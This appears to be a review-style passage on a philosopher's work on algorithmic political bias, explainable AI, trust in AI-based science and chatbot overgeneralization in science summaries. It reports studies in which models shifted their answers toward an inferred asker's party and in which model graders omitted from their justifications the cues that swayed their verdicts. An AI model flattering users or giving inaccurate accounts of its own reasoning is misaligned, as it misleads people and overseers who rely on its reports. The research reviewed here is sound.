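The 72% is impressive, but the algorithm was told that each pair contained one liberal and one conservative, so an employer looking at a single photograph has a harder task. Text seems to be more revealing. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used text from the US Congress to look for traces of party inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Scores along a single direction in the model's internal states put a random Republican text and a random Democratic text in the correct order about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the component along that direction changed what the model wrote. A model can therefore represent party in a way that affects its output, which makes Peters's worry more realistic, although politicians' words are much more partisan than the average CV.

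Recent tests of political bias mostly look at what language models say. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 survey questions about policy to place models on the same scale as American voters. The most liberal models came out well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied who seemed to be asking, from a progressive Democrat to a conservative Republican, and every model's answers moved towards the asker's party. Neither result shows whether a model would turn down a conservative for a job. Testing that requires changing the politics on otherwise identical applications, as Iyengar and Westwood did with human judges.

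Researchers have run such tests for race and gender. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of CVs for each of 24,024 job postings. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by about two percentage points, as human employers do in field experiments, but the bias reversed in later generations. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect this comes from developers' efforts to train bias out. If so, Peters is right that norms influence what developers correct, though they seem to have overcorrected.

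Developers may no longer overlook political bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) includes instructions that tell hiring models to ignore political orientation along with race and gender. Political bias in AI has also become a public dispute. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* mentions President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. That dispute is mainly about what chatbots say, though, rather than the algorithmic rejection of people that Peters was writing about.

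His remedies are tentative. Politically mixed teams of developers might catch each other's biases, but people whose convictions clash with those of Silicon Valley may not want to work there. Stronger norms against political hostility might help too, though they could silence people who have good reason to be angry.

### Does the bias entrench people's politics?

In *Algorithmic political bias*, a friendly reply from August 2022, Ulrik Franke added another risk. Franke draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that people often grow into the categories others put them in. If applicants expect algorithms to sort them into liberals and conservatives and to favour one side, they may learn to look like that side, and the undecided may commit themselves. Franke thinks this is bad for democracy because no party stands for everything worth pursuing, so it is healthy for voters to swing between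 parties over time, which entrenched voters don't do.

Peters (2022) replied to Franke within weeks in *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization*. He points out that ballots are secret, so someone who pretends to be conservative to get a job can still vote as she likes. Franke therefore needs to explain why she would really become more conservative. Peters suggests an explanation that he calls "implied political labelling". His evidence is the advertising study that he used again in *Politicizing Mindshaping*. Besides the "green" product, the study included an advert for a sophisticated brand of watch. People rated themselves as more sophisticated after seeing it if they believed that an algorithm had chosen it for them based on their browsing, because they took the advert as a sign of what sort of person they were. Adverts and articles that seem to be chosen for a liberal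 might make people feel more liberal in the same way, especially since many people trust algorithms' judgments more than human ones. Peters notes that nobody had tested this for explicitly political labels.

Peters then argues for the opposite effect. Hacking also described people who reject a label and change so that it no longer fits. If an applicant knows that software can detect her politics but doesn't know which side the next employer favours, she is safest if she has no strong politics to detect. Most people dislike risk, and many are tired of partisanship. Peters thinks that convincing others of one's neutrality usually requires being neutral, so some people would actually become more moderate. Raising awareness of the bias might therefore reduce polarization.

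This reply applies the secret ballot argument in only one direction. If the woman who plays the conservative can still vote as she likes, so can a woman who deletes her angry posts and plays the moderate. And if convincing others requires real belief, the same is true of Franke's job-seekers, and Franke no longer needs implied labelling to explain why they change. The two cases differ because applicants have a reason to pick the favoured side if they know which way the bias goes, and to stay in the middle if they don't. Peters claims only that both effects are possible, and leaves the question of which is larger to experiments.

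### Are people as opaque as machines?

Even the developers of a complex AI system often can't say why it rejected someone. One response is to add a second program that explains the first. LIME, a well-known example, makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It can then list the features that seem to have mattered, as in "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". But LIME only infers how the other system works, and it can be wrong.

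John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more than this is a double standard, because people can't report the real causes of their decisions either. Cameron Buckner made a similar argument, citing experiments on "choice blindness". In one, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap and gave sincere reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

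Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the "equal opacity argument" and answers it with mindshaping, this time directed at oneself. Suppose a recruiter says she turned an applicant down for lack of experience. That may not have been the real cause, but she has now told her colleagues what to expect of her, and they will call her inconsistent if she hires someone just as inexperienced the next day. So she will tend to make experience count from now on. Her reason is regulative, meaning that stating it leads her to think and act in line with it afterwards.

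Peters contrasts her with a system that predicts whether convicts will reoffend. The system relies on ethnicity, but the program that explains it reports age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data, the explanation will often predict the system's verdicts correctly. It will stay false until a programmer notices, because the explaining program has no influence on the system. Giving it such influence would often defeat the purpose of using a complex system, since any extra accuracy would be lost if the simple explanation determined the verdicts.

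Peters also thinks human intuitions can have better origins than a machine's decisions. A doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to explain it, because she has forgotten the reasons she learned in training. Her judgment still derives from those reasons, whereas a machine has only found correlations in data. He admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

The evidence on misreported reasons doesn't refute Peters, and he uses some of it himself. When participants later saw the same faces again, those who had been tricked kept choosing the face they had defended. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, people received false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many accepted it, and their views were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

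However, these studies show people sticking to a *choice*. Peters needs them to stick to the stated *reason*, for instance by preferring other faces with the same smile, and the experiments he cites don't test that. He argues instead that if stated reasons were unreliable, people would constantly accuse each other of inconsistency, and they don't. But someone would have to compare many decisions to notice the inconsistency. A recruiter who always cites inexperience, but is stricter about it with conservatives, could go undetected for years. Peters had warned about this kind of bias in his paper on politics six months earlier. And even if the recruiter makes her later decisions fit her stated reason, the applicant she has already rejected still got a false explanation.

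This is enough to defend his limited claim that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent, which he reads Zerilli and colleagues as denying. It also supports his warning about AI systems that give human-sounding reasons. People trust a doctor's reasons partly because they expect her to stand by them, and they may extend the same trust to a program that can't stand by its reasons.

Language models complicate the contrast because they now give both the verdict and the reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that grade texts by adding irrelevant cues such as age or education. Cues about age strongly shifted the verdicts, but the models almost never mentioned them in their justifications. When the models judged creative writing, most cues had more influence and the models mentioned them less. Gender made almost no difference to the verdicts. The models included Claude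 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old.

So these models' explanations were inaccurate in much the same way as people's are in the choice-blindness experiments. The study didn't test whether a model's stated reasons affect its later verdicts, which is what matters for Peters's argument. They could do so at least within a conversation, because a language model produces each word from the text so far, including its own. In a new conversation that text is normally gone. Peters's argument is therefore strongest against separate explaining programs like LIME, and he said only that AI systems "currently" lack the regulative link.

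### Trust in AI-based science

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how knowledge works in science that uses opaque AI. Scientists have to rely on results they can't check themselves, and on the accounts of scientific knowledge she considers satisfactory, this requires trust between people who can take responsibility for their work. She argued that an AI system can't take responsibility, and neither can a scientist who uses it without knowing how it reached its results. Peters objected in January 2024, Koskinen replied in May, and Peters answered her in June in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024).

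Koskinen's central example is a researcher who has an AI system classify a huge data set. Classifying involves choices, some of which depend on values, and colleagues must be able to ask what the criteria were and why a particular item was classified as it was. If they know the researcher can't answer, they have no rational basis for trusting her. Koskinen argues that explainable AI doesn't help, because its rationalizations don't let anyone check whether the choices were acceptable.

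Peters replies that this standard would also rule out trust in human scientists. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's from a brain scan can point to the plaques she sees, describe her training and cite her record. She can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her, but her colleagues trust her anyway. If that is enough, Peters thinks AI can in principle offer something similar. Explanation programs highlight the features that mattered, and developers can check the result, for instance by hiding those features to see whether the system performs worse, or by comparing several explanation programs. He adds that accuracy alone is not sufficient, and that scientific experts should help design the system and its explanations should be faithful enough for what is at stake. He concedes that current methods may still need much improvement.

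Peters and Koskinen also disagree about developers' responsibility. Peters had objected that Koskinen's view lets developers escape responsibility, since they could plead that their system is opaque. She answered that they may be morally and legally responsible because they built something whose workings they can't vouch for. Peters thinks developers are also responsible for the system as a source of knowledge, because they choose the training data, test the system and correct it. He adds that trust comes in degrees, so scientists could trust AI-based research somewhat less than other research without rejecting it.

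Koskinen could have quoted Peters's 2022 paper against him, since it said that people who state their reasons tend to hold themselves to them and that explanation programs have no such effect. A scientist who publishes her criteria is committed to applying them to the next case, which gives her colleagues a reason to trust her that an explanation program such as LIME doesn't provide. Peters could answer with his own description of what developers do. They can use an explanation program to find features that have little or no effect on the classifications, remove or change them, retrain the system and check again. This brings the system closer to the stated reasons. Explanation programs can also help developers see whether race or gender unduly affected the results. This helps less when a colleague asks why the system misclassified one particular item among millions, and Koskinen's account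 of trust depends on someone being able to answer.

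## Studies of explainable AI research and language models, 2023–2026

Peters's defence of AI-based science depends partly on explanation programs, which are useful only if people understand what they produce. Developers usually check this with user studies, in which they show people an AI system's decision and an explanation of it and ask, for example, whether the explanation is clear. Peters reviewed these studies with Mary Carman, a philosopher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, using much the same method as in his review of experimental philosophy. He then studied whether chatbots overgeneralize when they summarize research.

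### Who takes part in studies of explainable AI

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, analysed 220 user studies from January 2012 to July 2022. In 88.2% of the papers, they found no reason given for the number of people tested, such as a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size), a rule of thumb or a tight budget. They classed 68.2% of the papers as "unrestricted", meaning that they made at least one broad claim. Technical knowledge affects how people respond to AI explanations, but 107 of the 152 studies of laypeople showed no sign that the researchers had asked about it.

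A sample can be large enough even if researchers don't explain its size, so Peters and Carman checked whether papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, as they should if researchers fit their claims to their evidence. Among the 126 quantitative studies, the broader papers did tend to have larger samples, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), so they report no evidence of a link. When they left out papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, the difference became significant (p = 0.027). They kept those papers in the main analysis because they wanted to know how researchers generalize before reviewers restrain their claims. That is a fair reason, but the finding of "no evidence" depends on including those papers. The data do show that any link is weak, with a correlation of about 0.2 at most.

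Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, looked at where the participants came from in 206 studies from the same search. Nearly half of the papers didn't report this. Of the 107 that did, 87 had only WEIRD (roughly, Western) participants. Seventy-five of the 107 drew unrestricted conclusions, and 63 of those had tested only WEIRD people. Only 13 of the 206 papers acknowledged that culture might limit their results. Peters and Carman also checked whether 34 literature reviews had noticed the problem. Two commented on participants' backgrounds and one warned against overgeneralizing, while 28 generalized broadly themselves.

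These figures are almost the same as those for experimental philosophy, and it is again unclear whether a bias or a writing habit is responsible.

Peters and Carman argue that people in different cultures probably want different kinds of explanation from AI. Many explanation programs describe an AI system the way Westerners often describe a person, by citing what goes on inside it. One app, for instance, told users that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that people in individualist countries such as the United States tend to explain conduct by beliefs or character, while people in collectivist countries such as India, China and Korea more often cite roles, rules or circumstances. People in collectivist countries are more likely, for example, to say that a nurse helped a patient because caring for patients is her role. So Peters and Carman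 suggest that the app could instead tell people that the exercise suited most other users at their level. Of the studies they reviewed, 88.8% tested explanations that cite a system's internal workings. Only 3.4% considered explanations that cite things like social rules or context, and none compared how people respond to the two.

The psychological evidence makes this worth testing but doesn't settle it. Most of the evidence concerns explanations of human behavior, and people may want different explanations from a machine. The findings are also averages, and Peters and Carman stress how much people within a country vary. One study, though also not about AI, is a little closer to what designers need to know. It found that Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of ambiguous situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones.

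The comparison between a machine's workings and a person's mind is also loose. Peters and Carman count a list of the features that most influenced a decision as an internal explanation. But if a bank's software lists an applicant's low income and short time in her job, the explanation refers to her circumstances, and someone from a collectivist culture might find it satisfactory. Peters and Carman accept that they lack the data to know, and they ask researchers to test this experimentally.

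### How chatbots summarize research

Peters had found overgeneralization in philosophy, medicine and AI research, and language models learn from texts in all three fields. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested whether the models also broaden the claims they summarize. Chin-Yee, a haematologist and philosopher at Western University in Canada, had already worked with Peters on the medical review.

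They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from a set of 200, half from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals. The other 600 were summaries of full medical articles. Two researchers classified a text's conclusions as "generalized" if they included at least one generic, one result in the present tense or one recommendation. For example, according to one abstract, a weekly dose of dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

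Peters and Chin-Yee tested every model on the 100 medical abstracts, so these allow the clearest comparison. The table shows how many of the 100 texts had generalized conclusions.

| Source of the text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
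| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The study's most widely reported figure, 73%, comes from this table. When the prompt warned against inaccuracies, 93 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's 100 summaries of medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves, a difference of 73 percentage points. This is the result for the worst model with the worst prompt, and it doesn't mean that chatbots get 73% of science wrong. The models also had more opportunity to introduce generalizations when summarizing medical abstracts, because 88 of the 100 non-medical abstracts already had generalized conclusions.

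The warning against inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, and only Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect is like that of people trying not to think of a pink elephant and then being unable to stop. Another possible explanation is that the warning led models to write longer summaries, with more sentences in which a broad claim could appear. One such claim was enough to count, and the analysis doesn't adjust for length. Peters and Chin-Yee also tried asking models to take a deep breath and work step by step, which made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, did seem to help. At 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

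They conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this within each company's line of models, apart from ChatGPT-4.5. However, DeepSeek, which had no predecessor in the study, did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo when the request was plain. They suspect that training is responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, broad ones. They also report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is a favorable description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts contained, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

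The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' summaries to contain broad generalizations. That figure is an odds ratio, which makes a difference look bigger when the outcome is common. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, the paper reports an odds ratio of 39, but the number of texts with broad generalizations was only about four and a half times as high (89 summaries against 20 abstracts). Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate a result, might do worse than the digest's writers.

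### Later models, and what a summary is for

There seems to be no direct repeat of the study on the newer models that have since replaced these. The closest test is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had five mostly small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and measured whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model and task, the certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of sentences, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. This is a different error from overgeneralizing, since a claim can be certain and still narrow, but dropping a "may" misleads readers in a similar way. LLaMA 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, had the worst average, which gives some hope that the trend Peters and Chin-Yee saw has not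 continued.

Belem and colleagues also disagree with them about remedies. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem without removing it. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word, made the problem worse.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee count any broadening of the original text as an error, whether or not the broader claim is true. He argues that journals make abstracts short and cautious, and that readers may want a summary to explain what a finding means. Scientists do this themselves in their discussion sections, often more boldly than the chatbots did. Grawitch therefore thinks the study measures how closely models stick to a text, and cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. He also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with ChatGPT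 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear, though he calls this anecdotal.

Grawitch is right that the count includes harmless changes. "Coffee did not increase" and "coffee does not increase" will often serve a reader equally well. Peters and Chin-Yee had already accepted that broad claims can be justified and useful, but argued that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. A stronger reply, which Grawitch doesn't discuss, is that they also compared the summaries of full articles with the articles themselves, and the models still generalized far more often. The experts' digest also shows that people can write summaries that are useful, at least to doctors, without broadening the claims.

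In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) think the important question is whether a reader can still recover the context that a summary leaves out. This standard might suit both sides. By that standard, a change of tense may be harmless if the summary also describes the trial, but "effective and safe" is a problem if the reader can't tell for whom or for how long.

### How people and chatbots rate generics

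A generic in a summary does more harm if readers take it more broadly than the scientist meant it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers do so. They surveyed 432 people: 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also ran the survey 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

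The survey used 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to act on it, for example by reading more or sharing it. The table shows how much each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

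| Group | Applies widely | Credible | Likely to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so a higher degree alone doesn't seem to make people more cautious.

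Several of the team's preregistered predictions failed. The chatbots gave the highest ratings, though the team had expected laypeople to. Participants overall rated past-tense claims as slightly more credible than generics, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team had also expected wording to affect scientists less than laypeople or chatbots, but when a generic was changed to the past tense, psychologists' ratings of how widely the claim applied fell by about half a point more than laypeople's.

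Peters and colleagues use this last result to choose between two explanations of the experts' caution. If experts assumed that their colleagues' generics came with unspoken qualifications, they should have rated generics and qualified claims much alike. Instead, they distinguished the two more sharply than laypeople did, which suggests that they notice when a generic is too broad. But biomedical researchers didn't mark down medical generics more than psychological ones, as they should have if experts are especially alert to overly broad claims in their own field. The team suggests that psychology's well-known replication problems have made everyone warier of its claims.

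The experts' caution also raises a problem for Peters's theory that scientists generalize automatically. When the team asked which wording best reports a significant result, only 7 of the 240 experts chose the bare generic, yet scientists write many generics. The paper suggests that the bias may affect how scientists write more than how they judge. It also suggests that they use generics because they are shorter, which would not require a bias.

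The chatbots' ratings are harder to interpret. The statistical analysis counted each run as a participant, but unlike 50 different people, 50 runs all come from one system, and they vary partly because of settings that the companies don't disclose. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which reports a similar comparison of people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, calls the assumption that such variation resembles human variation "highly contestable". More runs give a more precise estimate of how ChatGPT-5 responds, but not of how other models do. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* adds that nobody yet knows when a finding about one model extends to others. Peters and colleagues say that the ratings are patterns in a model's output and don't show beliefs, and they list testing only two models as a limitation.

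A high rating isn't necessarily a mistake. Many trials support the claim about statins, and DeepSeek often cited related research to justify its ratings. The team suggests that models may write generics so often because they overrate them. DeepSeek's answers don't fit this explanation well, because it rated generics as far more credible than laypeople did but chose the bare generic as the best way to report a result in only 2 of 50 runs, compared with 26 for ChatGPT-5.

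In *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models write in generics. They used a classifier to score each clause in an essay as 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how generic it was, and then averaged the scores. Essays by American school students mostly scored around 0.5 to 0.6, while essays on the same topics by models, including ChatGPT 5.2, scored around 0.7 to 0.8. Adults' essays from the magazine *Aeon* scored about the same as the students', so the gap is probably not due to the students' age. The classifier's scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a rank correlation of 0.41), although the classifier and the raters mostly picked out the same essays as the most generic. The results are about style rather than accuracy, since an essay on a topic like community service has no data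 to overstate.

This style may be spreading to scientists' own writing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the use of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. The timing is consistent with the models having caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

### His advice to users, developers and scientists

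For people who use chatbots to summarize research, Peters and Chin-Yee recommend using Claude or an older model and setting the temperature to 0 where the software allows it. They also suggest not telling the chatbot to avoid inaccuracies. This advice quickly became dated. Belem and colleagues' results count against using a low temperature, and when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite research findings as news, it changed the certainty of 74.8% of them. It is safer to check a summary's main claim against the original, especially whom the researchers studied and for how long.

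Peters and Chin-Yee advise developers to score new models on how often they broaden claims, which is useful whichever model scores best. They also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This may do little for the public, because laypeople in the generics study took even past-tense claims to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this. Of the people in that study who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests", so an instruction to use that phrase may work better.

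Peters and Carman ask researchers who test explainable AI to justify their sample sizes, report participants' technical and cultural backgrounds, and state the limits of their findings. They also want journals to recruit reviewers from more cultures and to reconsider the pressure for brevity, which encourages authors to cut qualifications. Peters does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI.
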